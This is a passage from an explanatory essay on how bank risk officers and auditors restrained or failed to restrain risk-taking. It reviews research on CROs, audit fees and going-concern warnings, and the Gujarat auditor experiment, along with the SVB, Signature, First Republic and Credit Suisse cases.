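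Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that both explanations matter in practice and are very difficult to separate. They claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result. The link between strong risk functions and smaller losses is fairly solid, but how much of it the CROs themselves caused is uncertain. After the crisis, Congress passed a law that made every large bank strengthen its risk function, which allows a better test.

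### Reporting lines and relative pay

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, found that banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had higher share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else. Most of the usual signs of good governance, such as a board with many independent directors, had either no clear link with performance or a negative one.

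When a CRO reports directly to the board, the third step of resistance, telling someone outside the management chain, becomes a routine part of the job. Direct reporting would also have made it harder for Washington Mutual's management to quietly drop Cathcart from the board's agenda. But Aebi and colleagues measured banks' performance, not whether any CRO reported a problem to the board, and a board that wanted to hear from its CRO was probably more careful anyway.

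Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2009) provide the most direct evidence on relative pay. In *Financial Regulation and Securitization*, a study of subprime loans, they measured a risk manager's power by the manager's share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives. According to Ellul and Yerramilli's summary, lenders with more powerful risk managers made loans that defaulted less often.

Default rates are in some ways a better measure than share prices, which also depend on how frightened investors are. The finding concerns the business in which Vanasek and McMurray tried to enforce standards. It suggests that risk managers elsewhere had some success, or at least that lenders who paid them well were pickier about loans. But those lenders could have paid them well because they were already picky, so the study has the same difficulty separating cause from effect.

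### When appointing a risk officer went with more risk

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) reached a very different result. They followed 157 American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that banks that appointed a CRO went on to make more use of new, complex and untested derivatives. The researchers, who are sociologists, explain the increase by what CROs wanted and how other managers reacted to them.

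According to UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), a summary of a talk by Dobbin, many commercial banks appointed CROs in response to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, part of a wave of regulation around the turn of the century. Earlier research had found that compliance staff usually push firms to do more than the law requires, because exaggerating the threat of punishment makes their own jobs more important. Dobbin argued that CROs behaved differently because they had learned to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit after a deduction for the risk taken to earn it.

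Suppose a bank could safely lose $10 billion and its current positions could lose $6 billion. A traditional risk manager would probably like the $4 billion margin. A CRO who wants the highest risk-adjusted return might see it as waste, because the bank could earn more from its shareholders' money without breaking any limit. Derivatives made it easy to use up the margin precisely. Pernell said that CROs thought a margin for error "didn't serve shareholders", according to a press release from the American Sociological Association. Using up the margin works only if the $6 billion estimate is right. If the true figure is $11 billion, the bank has given up the margin that would have covered most of the error.

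Interviews from the time partly support this account. CROs told American Banker that their job was to make sure the bank earned enough for its risks. Of the eight influential CROs in Mikes's study, the four who relied on models closely resemble those Pernell and colleagues describe. Mikes calls them "strategic controllers" because they built risk into how the bank measured its businesses' performance. The other four were "strategic advisors", experts whose opinion counted in big decisions.

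In other work on banks, Mikes contrasts risk staff who are enthusiastic about measurement with staff who doubt it and prefer to show top management alternative scenarios. So training in risk-adjusted returns was not the only tradition in the profession. The enthusiasts believed they had measured the danger correctly, so it is unfair even to them when a University of Toronto article likens appointing CROs to making a pyromaniac the fire warden.

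The other explanation concerns the managers of a bank's trading desks and has little to do with the CRO's own views. Psychologists call people's tendency to behave worse after doing something that makes them feel responsible "moral licensing". Pernell and colleagues argue that organisations can behave similarly, and that once a bank had appointed a CRO, these managers did less to police their own risks because managing risk was now somebody else's job.

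This could make a bank more dangerous even if its CRO was competent and cautious. A trading desk usually knows its positions better than anyone else at the bank, so if the desk becomes less careful, a CRO who sees those positions later and in less detail may not fully make up for it.

It is less certain that the appointments caused the increase. A bank planning to trade more derivatives had a good reason to hire a CRO first, and supervisors would probably have expected it to. The study also measured the use of derivatives, not losses from them, and derivatives can reduce risk as well as increase it. Still, the rapid growth of untested products at banks that had just hired someone to control risk is a bad sign.

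### Having a risk officer and having a powerful one

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared different things. Pernell and colleagues examined what happened when banks appointed a CRO. Nearly all the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's comparison for the crisis years had a CRO, so it mainly shows whether CROs with high standing and a good risk committee did better than CROs without them. Creating the post could have increased risk on average even if giving it real power reduced risk.

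Suppose a trading desk stops eight of every ten reckless trades by itself. The bank then appoints a CRO, and the desk relaxes and stops only five. A weak CRO who stops one of the other five brings the total to six, which is worse than before, while a powerful CRO who stops four brings it to nine, which is better. In this example, the CRO must stop at least three of the remaining five to make up for the desk's lost vigilance.

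Ellul and Yerramilli considered the possibility that banks appointed risk managers without real powers merely to satisfy supervisors. They expected such appointments to make no difference, but the appointments do harm if Pernell and colleagues are right about licensing.

Differences in CROs' power fit less well with the idea that CROs themselves favoured derivatives. If they did, banks with the most powerful CROs should have had the most derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli's estimates for derivatives trading in the crisis years point in that direction but are too imprecise to rule out chance. They do not show that powerful CROs held derivatives back.

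A CRO who cared about risk-adjusted returns could have approved derivatives that seemed to pay well for their risk and rejected mortgages that paid too little for theirs. That bank would have had more derivatives and fewer bad loans, which is consistent with the findings of both studies. Whether it was safer would depend on how accurately the CRO had measured the risk of the derivatives.

According to Dobbin, chief executives and institutional investors with large stakes in a bank held its CRO back from risky derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more institutional shareholders had higher tail risk, which seems to contradict this. Both can be true if an investor with a large stake watches one bank closely, while an investor with small stakes in many banks is happy for each bank to gamble.

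### What bankers believed about housing

All these studies attribute risk-taking mainly to incentives and control, but bankers may have bought mortgage securities because they thought house prices would hold up. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at what bankers did with their own homes.

The study used public records to trace the personal property dealings of about 400 mid-level managers who worked on mortgage securities and similar products, drawn from the attendees of a 2006 industry conference. It did the same for lawyers and for stock analysts who did not cover housing, as comparison groups. A manager who knew that a crash was coming might still have sold mortgage securities at work to earn a bonus, but would have had every reason to sell their own house, or at least not to buy a second one.

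On average, the managers did not sell their homes before prices fell, and they were no more cautious about buying between 2004 and 2006 than the comparison groups. Some were particularly eager buyers. Second homes are especially informative because buying one is optional, whereas a family may keep its main home through a crash for the sake of schools and friends.

Evidence about bank chief executives is similar. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks did worse in the crisis when their chief executives' incentives were better aligned with shareholders' interests, as Ellul and Yerramilli report. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found that paying chief executives in stock options did not make performance worse. If the main problem had been that executives knowingly gambled at their shareholders' expense, better alignment should have helped. The finding makes more sense if many executives expected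 their banks' investments to pay off.

Neither study examined risk officers. A manager could also be confident about house prices and still know that many loans in a particular pool relied on false incomes. Some bankers, including Vanasek and Killinger at Washington Mutual, clearly saw the danger. People also find it easier to trust a market when their pay depends on it, and in that case revenue pressure and sincere optimism are not really separate explanations.

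A shared mistake cannot explain everything either. If every bank had made the same error, the strength of a bank's risk function should not have predicted how it fared, but it did. Beliefs probably also differed between banks, however. Leaders who were nervous about housing would have been more likely both to promote their CRO and to lend carefully, and Ellul and Yerramilli could not fully separate the effect of such beliefs from the effect of the risk function itself.

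Paying risk staff more and having them report directly to the board does not help if they share the traders' optimism, as they did at UBS. Giving them more power may even do harm, because their mistaken view then carries more authority. The same problem affects any group of checkers who learned from the same data and models as the people they check, even if the group is formally independent.

Hiring a pessimist would have protected a bank from this mistake, but a bank can't know in advance which pessimist will be right. Asking questions whose answers don't depend on a forecast is more practical. The sceptical risk staff Mikes describes, who gave top management alternative scenarios, were no better placed than the traders to predict house prices. They only had to ask how much the bank would lose if prices fell by a fifth, and whether it could survive.

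## Statistical and experimental studies of auditors

Auditors are easier to study than risk officers in one respect, because a listed American bank publishes its auditor's name, fee and opinion every year. The opinion by itself reveals little, since almost every bank gets a clean one. Researchers have therefore relied mostly on indirect signs, such as whether a bank's audit fee rose with its risk.

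### Auditors and bank failures

Jin, Kanagaretnam and Lobo (2011), in *Ability of accounting and audit quality variables to predict bank failure*, tested whether facts available in 2006 could predict which American banks would fail in the crisis. They ran the test on all banks with the necessary data, and again on a smaller group that had either failed or looked weak in 2007. Auditor type, which in this kind of research usually means whether a bank used a Big Four firm, reliably predicted failure in both groups. The bank's capital, loan growth, loan mix and the share of its loans it had securitized did too. Whether the auditor specialized in banks helped to predict failure only in the smaller group.

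Kanagaretnam, Lim and Lobo (2010), in *Auditor reputation and earnings management*, looked for signs that managers of banks in 29 countries had adjusted reported profits to pass a benchmark, for example by turning a small loss into a small profit. Banks did this less when their auditor was of a more reputable type or specialised in banking.

Banks with better auditors may have stayed out of trouble because those auditors had safer clients, rather than because the audits were better. Suppose two firms do equally good audits for 100 banks each. Sound banks have a 5 percent chance of failing, and weak banks have a 20 percent chance. One firm fears lawsuits and turns most weak banks away, so it has 80 sound clients and 20 weak ones. Its rival has 20 sound clients and 80 weak ones. On average, 8 of the cautious firm's clients fail and 17 of its rival's do, even though the audits made no difference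 to any of them.

Banks also choose their auditors, and a bank with something to hide may prefer a firm that badly needs its fee. This matters a great deal for judging whether auditors restrained anyone. A supervisor who only wants to predict failures can ignore it, because the choice of auditor is a useful warning sign whatever the reason for it.

Minutti Meza matched specialist auditors' clients with other auditors' clients by industry, size and performance, and the apparent advantage of specialists disappeared. There was also no sign that specialists did better work for Arthur Andersen's former clients, which had to find new auditors in 2002. These results cast doubt on the benefits of specialisation, but they do not directly test whether a Big Four audit made a bank safer.

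### Whether audit fees followed risk

An auditor who thinks a client has become riskier should do more work, charge more to cover the risk of a lawsuit, or both. Doogar, Rowe and Sivadasan (2015), in *Asleep at the Wheel (Again)?*, compared bank audits for 2006 and 2007 with those for 2005. They found that auditors' attention had shifted in line with the risks in banks' accounts. Fees were higher at banks that wrote off more loans and at those that held more mortgage securities not backed by a government agency. They concluded that auditors could recognise how the worsening economy was affecting the accounts.

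Desai, Rajgopal and Yu, in *Were Information Intermediaries Sensitive to the Financial Statement-based Leading Indicators*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied American bank holding companies, 30 of which failed between 2008 and 2010. The average audit fee rose from $1.77 million in March 2005 to $1.88 million in March 2008, which was less than inflation, and it fell at the banks that later failed. Of about a dozen signs of risk in the accounts, only high income from interest and fees relative to loans was consistently associated with higher audit fees. Such income can mean that a bank is lending to borrowers who may not repay.

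Desai and colleagues tried to reconcile the two results by adding loan write-offs and the same type of mortgage securities to their own analysis, but neither had a clear link with fees. They suggest the two measures overlap with the broader set of risks already in it. Fees are also a crude measure of auditors' attention. In 2004, auditors had to test large companies' financial controls for the first time, and this work was unusually expensive. As it became cheaper, an auditor could have spent more time on a bank's loans without raising the total fee.

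Another possibility is that auditors left some of the work to bank supervisors. Ghosh, Jarva and Ryan (2017), in *Do Bank Regulation and Supervision Displace Bank Auditing?*, argue that supervision gives auditors a reason to put less effort into auditing banks than similar firms. They found that banks disclosed fewer material weaknesses than those firms and corrected their published accounts less often. Supervisors may have prevented such problems, but auditors who did less work would also have found fewer.

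Short sellers, outsiders who make money when a share price falls, did respond to the risk by increasing their bets against banks well before the crisis. Desai and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the usual reasons for such bets, the bets rose from 0.66 percent of a bank's shares in March 2005 to 2.40 percent in March 2007. At the banks that later failed, they rose from 0.95 to 3.68 percent. The bets were largest at banks whose accounts showed signs of danger, such as heavy lending on commercial property.

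The auditors deserve some credit for this, because the accounts they approved contained useful warnings. Bad loans, property lending and reliance on large deposits at the end of 2006 helped predict which banks would fail. Short sellers earned money by acting on bad news, while an auditor who did so risked losing a client. Stock analysts and the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which also had reasons to keep banks happy, barely changed their views. But analysts whose employers had sold shares for a bank were no more positive about it than other analysts, so conflicts of interest do not fully explain the difference.

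Desai and colleagues also looked for signs that auditors had dropped risky clients. They found no clear link between a bank's risk and whether it changed auditors, and the banks that switched were not unusually likely to leave the Big Four. It therefore seems unlikely that large firms dropped the riskiest banks just before the crisis, although they could have turned such banks away years earlier.

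Even if Doogar and colleagues are right, a higher fee shows only that the auditor noticed a risk. The bank could pay the fee and still receive a clean opinion.

### Warnings before banks failed

Going-concern warnings are a better test of whether auditors told anyone. In Desai and colleagues' sample, auditors issued one such warning for 2005 and none for 2006 or 2007. But many of the 30 failures came in 2009 or 2010, after the one-year period that auditors had to consider when signing the 2007 accounts.

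*Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure* (2025) covers a much longer period, from 2002 to 2023, using 4,992 annual observations of 414 listed American banks. The bank closed within the next twelve months in 156 of these observations, by the study's count, and the auditor had given no warning in 140 of them, or 90 percent. Auditors issued 46 warnings in total, 30 of them about banks that did not close within the year.

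The warnings were still informative. About 35 percent of them preceded a closure, compared with 3 percent of all observations, so a bank with a warning was roughly eleven times as likely to close as the average bank. However, the lack of a warning was only weak evidence that a bank was safe, because auditors gave so few warnings.

The 90 percent figure probably overstates the auditors' failures. The closures involved only 22 banks, or about seven observations each, which seems too many if each observation is supposed to come a year before a closure. The 16 correct warnings might have covered most of those banks or only a few. The study also counts some buyouts as closures, and an auditor had no reason to give a healthy bank a going-concern warning just because it was about to leave the stock market.

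The same study reports that auditors who dominated a state's banking market missed fewer closures and gave fewer false alarms. The researchers think that local specialists know their clients better. But these auditors also gave fewer warnings overall, as one would expect if their clients were sounder, and auditors with sounder clients have fewer closures to miss. The researchers matched banks with similar characteristics to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that characteristics they did not measure could still have biased the results.

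### Fees and independence

If auditors are more lenient with valuable clients, they should tolerate more questionable accounting from banks that pay unusually high fees. Kanagaretnam, Krishnan and Lobo tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Auditor Independence in the Banking Industry* (2008) using loan-loss provisions, the amounts banks deduct from profit for bad loans. They estimated each bank's normal provision and the fees it would normally have paid its auditor, then compared the actual amounts with these estimates. For example, a bank that deducted $8 million when its expected provision was $10 million reported $2 million more profit before tax than expected.

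Kanagaretnam, Krishnan and Lobo found no link between unexpected fees and this kind of profit management at large banks. At small banks, with less than $500 million in assets, higher unexpected fees were associated with lower provisions and therefore higher profits. A federal law required large banks' managers to evaluate their financial controls and auditors to report on that evaluation, but it exempted small banks. The extra scrutiny may have protected auditors' independence, but large banks also differed in many other ways, such as having more investors who might sue.

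The result for small banks suggests, but does not prove, that fees made auditors lenient. A bank with disorderly records needs more auditing, and its managers may also be more likely to set aside too little for bad loans. The result for large banks does not rule out leniency by their auditors. At New Century, KPMG's lead partner feared losing the client, and an auditor can have that fear whether the fee is higher or lower than expected. Every bank in the study paid its own auditor, so the comparison cannot show how the auditors would have behaved if someone else had paid them.

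### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came much closer to answering that question. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports.

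The system still worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly chose about half the plants, randomly assigned each one an auditor, and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors were paid 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter were paid 35,000.

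The remaining plants went on hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, engineers repeated readings at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. For fine particles in the air, auditors had reported 7 percent of plants as over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent were. Auditors had reported 73 percent of plants as below the limit but within a quarter of it, and the engineers found 19 percent in that range. A reading slightly under the limit kept the client out of trouble and looked more believable than a very low one.

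Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. Under the new system, the gap fell to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

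Plants in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. The proportion of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average drop also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

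The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from ending payment by the client. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. With checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. The accuracy bonus seems to have improved reporting further, because reported pollution jumped when it began. But the bonus began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison.

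### What carries over to banks

The best reason to apply the Gujarat results to banks is that the same audit firms behaved differently when their incentives changed. Bank auditors faced a similar conflict of interest, and the results suggest that neither term limits nor threats of punishment that nobody believes are enough to remove it.

Duflo and colleagues also cite two studies from finance. The first compared two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies had more business at stake. The second found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing CDO ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business of issuing them. Neither study was an experiment, but both concern judgments about credit, which are much closer to a bank auditor's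 work than water samples are.

The 80 percent reduction found in Gujarat cannot be applied to bank audits before the crisis, because nobody has a comparable estimate of how many of those audits were false. Gujarat's auditors also worked in a market with dozens of small firms and prices below the cost of an honest job, whereas large banks chose among a few famous firms that could lose a great deal from a scandal or a lawsuit. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market gives auditors better incentives, but given recent American history, they doubt that concentration is enough without regulation.

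Repeat checks would also be harder at a bank. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. A second auditor can check whether a mortgage exists, which would have mattered at Colonial, but has to use judgment to estimate how many borrowers will default in a recession. If both auditors expect house prices to keep rising, they will confirm each other's mistake. Paying auditors for accurate estimates is also difficult, because the right answer may not be known for years.

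Random assignment would be possible but more expensive. An auditor needs time to learn a large bank's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors might need assignments longer than a year. Someone would also have to act on the results. In Gujarat, accurate reports reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to impose a serious penalty. If a bank supervisor received honest reports but tolerated the problems they described, the bank's risks would probably stay just as large.

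### Insiders, outsiders and the discovery of fraud

Studies of fraud allow a rough comparison of people inside a company with those outside it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who had brought each one to light. In an earlier version of the study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) give these shares:

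| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| Media | 14% |
| SEC | 6% |

Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, people and institutions with an explicit duty to look for fraud discovered 35 percent of the cases. Afterwards they discovered slightly more than half. Dyck and colleagues think that access to information explains part of the pattern, since employees may come across a fraud in their daily work, whereas an auditor tests samples. Financial rewards for exposing frauds against the government made detection more likely without producing more frivolous lawsuits. Concern for reputation generally had a weak effect, except among journalists, which counts against the argument that reputation is enough to keep an audit firm vigilant.

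The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, covers a much wider range of organisations. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Employees' tips therefore uncovered more than a fifth of all the frauds. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), tips also uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, more than three times the share of the next most common method, so external audits can have uncovered at most about 14 percent.

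Most of these frauds were far too small to affect a big bank's accounts. The median loss in the 2026 edition was $104,000, and an auditor looking for material errors could easily miss a theft of that size without being careless. The large-company frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied are a better guide to what auditors should have found.

Both counts leave out frauds that nobody discovered, and they may also miss cases where an auditor made the company correct false figures before publication. A company also has far more employees than auditors, so employees can expose more frauds even if each employee is much less likely than an auditor to expose one.

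The employees in these studies were not necessarily risk officers. Matthew Lee, who warned Ernst & Young about Repo 105, worked in Lehman's finance division. The counts support giving staff throughout a company a safe way to report what they know, but they do not show that a CRO is more likely than an auditor to speak up. They also do not cover excessive risks that were legal. UBS's $50 billion of CDOs helped cause one of the largest losses of the crisis, but a risk officer who had persuaded the bank not to buy them would not have appeared in either count.

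## What happened when banks were required to strengthen both checks

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010, required publicly traded American bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules in 2014 and also required companies with at least $50 billion to have a CRO. The CRO had to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, so management could no longer lawfully drop the CRO from the agenda, as Washington Mutual's had done with Cathcart. An independent director had to chair the committee, which had to meet at least every quarter and include someone who had managed risk at a large firm. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the committee to $50 billion.

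The changes for auditors were smaller. Since 2019, auditors of large American listed companies have had to describe "critical audit matters", the parts of the audit that required especially difficult judgment. In 2013, British auditors began describing the main risks of error. British supervisors published a code in 2011 calling for regular meetings with bank auditors, and later began requiring written reports from the auditors of the biggest banks. But banks in both countries continued to pay their own auditors, the arrangement that had produced so many false readings in Gujarat.

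### Banks that had to create the posts

The American rules let researchers study banks that appointed a CRO or set up a risk committee because they had to. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, covered 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Of the 52 clearly above the $10 billion threshold, 14 had to set up a risk committee or change the one they had, and 38 already complied. Of the 23 above the $50 billion threshold, only four had to appoint a CRO.

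The researchers compared how much risk changed in each group, measuring risk mainly by the size of daily swings in a bank's share price. Other parts of the law, such as limits on trading, affected both groups, so a difference between them should reflect the new committee or CRO. Risk fell sharply in both groups after 2010, but no more at the banks that had to change than at the others. At the four banks that appointed a CRO, risk ended up about 23 percent higher than the comparison predicted.

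That last figure probably reflects the crisis more than the CROs. Suppose all banks have daily swings of 2 percent in calm years. In the crisis, swings reach 6 percent at banks that already have a CRO and 5 percent at banks that later have to appoint one, and afterwards both groups return to 2 percent. If half of the earlier years were crisis years, the average falls from 4 to 2 percent in the first group and from 3.5 to 2 percent in the second. The banks that had to appoint a CRO seem to have reduced their risk less, although both groups simply returned to their calm-year level. The real data had a similar pattern, and when Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the apparent increase was no longer statistically reliable.

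They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, and again found no reliable effect of the committee. They could not repeat this test for CROs because only three usable banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold.

The evidence on risk committees is therefore much better than the evidence on CROs. The study also counted a bank as having a CRO only if an executive had "risk" in their title. It would have counted a bank as having none even if the chief credit officer already oversaw every kind of risk, so the law may have changed little more than a title at some of the four banks. And share prices reflect only the risks investors notice.

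### Committees that banks chose for themselves

Balasubramanyan and colleagues note that their results do not show whether a bank becomes safer when it chooses to set up a risk committee. Later peer-reviewed research examined that question using large American banks from 2003 to 2018. Banks that set up a committee in 2010 or later were again no less risky afterwards. Banks that had set one up earlier lost less on their worst trading days, although their share prices were more volatile overall. Where these earlier committees had more members with a background in risk or finance, the banks also had fewer bad loans and earned better returns for the risk they took.

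This fits Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that the quality of a risk committee mattered, though here, too, careful boards may simply have recruited better members. Having a committee does not seem to have been enough, since large banks that had one in 2006 fared no better in the crisis than those without one.

In 2017 one of the researchers interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees. The chairs dealt mainly with the CRO, and none described a chief executive who got in the way. At these banks, then, it had become routine for the CRO to inform someone outside the management chain. But the committees spent about 54 percent of their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections, and rarely disagreed with management over risk policy. This could mean that the CRO and management settled problems before the meeting, which is the explanation a chair would naturally prefer,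 or that the committees seldom challenged them.

In *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime*, a 2026 Arizona Law Review article, Wishnick puts much of the blame on the rules. They require a committee to approve policies, receive the CRO's reports and keep records. But they require the largest banks' boards to protect the bank's safety only in relation to liquidity risk, the danger that a bank cannot pay what it owes on time. Among the committee charters of the 16 largest banks, ten do not mention safety, soundness or financial stability. Wishnick argues that committees therefore serve shareholders, who want more risk than is good for the public because they keep the gains while deposit insurance and other banks bear some of the losses.

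Rewriting the charters would probably not achieve much by itself. Wishnick is right that a committee can follow the procedures and still let a bank take reckless risks, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

### Silicon Valley Bank's missing risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its deposits tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022, the bonds lost value and depositors wanted more interest than the bonds earned. Deposit insurance did not cover 94 percent of the deposits, so customers had reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 SVB sold bonds and tried to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the following morning. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

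A bank of SVB's size had to have a CRO, but SVB's CRO left the post in April 2022 and the bank did not fill it until January 2023, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025). In September 2022 an executive told the board that about 40 percent of the risk division's controls were failing their tests. The vacancy made these problems harder to fix, but the main danger came from SVB's rapid growth and bond purchases, which happened while it still had a CRO.

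SVB's risk committee kept working during the vacancy. It met far more often than most, and its members included a former undersecretary of the Treasury and a former managing partner at Ernst & Young. According to Wishnick, when SVB broke one of its limits on interest rate risk in April 2022, the committee let staff change how the bank calculated the measure, which removed the breach without removing the risk. During 2022 the committee also approved the sale of hedges that protected SVB against rising rates, which increased the bank's reported profit that year. Three months before SVB failed, the committee let the bank pay $294 million to its parent company, partly so that the parent could pay its shareholders.

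These decisions look to Wishnick like a gamble by a troubled bank whose shareholders had little left to lose. The committee may instead have expected interest rates to fall, which would have made the hedges seem a waste of money. That belief would have been mistaken, like UBS's confidence in its CDOs, but it is a poor excuse for recalculating the limit, because a risk limit is supposed to protect a bank when its forecast is wrong.

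### What KPMG did with the supervisor's warnings

KPMG had audited SVB for 28 years, and on 24 February 2023, two weeks before the bank failed, it issued another unqualified opinion. KPMG met every quarter with SVB's supervisor, the Federal Reserve, whose officials said in April 2022 that they had significant concerns about the bank's risk management. KPMG asked whether this was typical of a bank growing into a stricter category of supervision. The officials replied that it was to a degree, but that their concern was "above average" and the findings showed "foundational weaknesses".

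In May the Federal Reserve formally ordered SVB to fix its internal audit department. The House of Lords committee had complained that auditors and supervisors hardly spoke to each other before 2008, but at SVB they did speak. KPMG concluded in August that the order did not affect its own work, because it did not rely on that department. It also reviewed 170 of the department's reports and decided that none had a direct effect on the accounts or on the controls over them.

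KPMG's audit plan included the risk of errors in estimating loan losses but not the risk from rising interest rates. The day before it finished the audit, KPMG completed a checklist on whether SVB could survive the coming year and identified no risks, though the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted at least six that the firm knew about. KPMG had also seen a draft annual report from which SVB had deleted an analysis showing a $4.7 billion loss to its equity from higher interest rates. The investigators found no sign that the auditors had asked why SVB deleted the analysis.

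KPMG's lead partner said that it was not the firm's job to assess a client's "risky or even reckless business strategy". KPMG also pointed out that regulators had regularly judged the bank unlikely to fail. The bond losses were also public knowledge. SVB's shares fell 30 percent after it announced third-quarter results, and in November 2022 the Wall Street Journal illustrated an article about banks' bond losses with a picture of SVB's chief executive.

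This defence is weaker on whether SVB could hold its bonds to maturity if depositors left. That was an accounting judgment, and KPMG had to decide as part of its audit whether SVB's answer was reasonable. A bank can keep a bond on its books at roughly what it paid, even if the market price has fallen, provided it intends to hold the bond until it matures and is able to do so. A bond that cost $100 and would now sell for $75 can stay at about $100. But if the bank sells some of these bonds early, it generally has to write down the rest to their market price. SVB carried 46 percent of its assets at roughly what it had paid, and by March 2023 they were worth about $15 billion less than it reported.

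On 5 August 2026 Judge Noël Wise allowed investors to add a securities fraud claim against KPMG, according to KTMC's *SVB Investor's Securities Fraud Claims Against KPMG Given Green Light*. KTMC, one of the law firms suing KPMG, says the claim draws on about 300 new allegations from KPMG's own files, and that the judge cited warning signs about SVB's ability to hold the bonds. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support the claim, so nobody has found that KPMG committed fraud. The Senate investigators, who worked for the subcommittee's Democratic minority, took no position on whether KPMG had broken auditing standards.

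### KPMG's efforts to keep its clients

The investigators also found evidence of revenue pressure. KPMG billed nearly $20 million for its 2022 audits of SVB, Signature Bank and First Republic, all of which failed in spring 2023. In SVB's final weeks, the directors considered inviting other firms to bid for the audit, partly because of regulators' criticism. KPMG's chief operating officer then made a surprise appearance at a closed board meeting. KPMG also looked into sponsoring a charity for $3 million to $4 million at the request of SVB's chief executive.

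KPMG clearly wanted to keep the client, but this does not show that it changed its opinion to do so. It had dismissed the Federal Reserve's warnings the previous August, months before these efforts. The prospect of another 28 years of fees could have influenced it then too, but KPMG could also have sincerely believed that interest rate risk was someone else's responsibility.

First Republic is more troubling in one respect, because KPMG did notice a problem there. In April 2023 its auditors privately questioned the assumptions behind the bank's claim that it could survive, but they did not mention their concerns at a board meeting on 21 April, ten days before the bank failed. KPMG took the first of the four steps of resistance and missed an easy chance to take the third.

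At Signature, the two checks were hardly separate. Its CRO had been the lead partner on KPMG's audit of the bank for 2021 and joined the bank three months after signing the opinion. The former partner kept a financial relationship with KPMG for 17 months after the move, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. A CRO with that history is less likely to notice what the audit missed, and the auditors may be reluctant to challenge a former boss, although someone who knows the bank's accounts that well could make a good CRO.

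### PwC's adverse opinion at Credit Suisse

In March 2023 Credit Suisse's auditor, PwC, publicly gave an adverse opinion on the Swiss bank's financial controls, though it accepted the accounts as fairly presented. Days later, on 19 March, UBS agreed to buy the bank. To make the deal possible, the Swiss National Bank provided $100 billion of emergency funding and the government promised to bear up to $9 billion of losses.

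PwC resisted Credit Suisse more than KPMG had resisted SVB. It found a serious weakness and told investors about it when bad news could do the bank the most harm. But its opinion concerned the bank's accounting, not the risks it took. Credit Suisse's most notorious mistake had come two years earlier, when it lost $5.5 billion financing the stock market bets of Archegos, a firm that invested one rich person's money. As at AIG, the auditor's objection gave investors better information, but only after the bank had already taken the risks.

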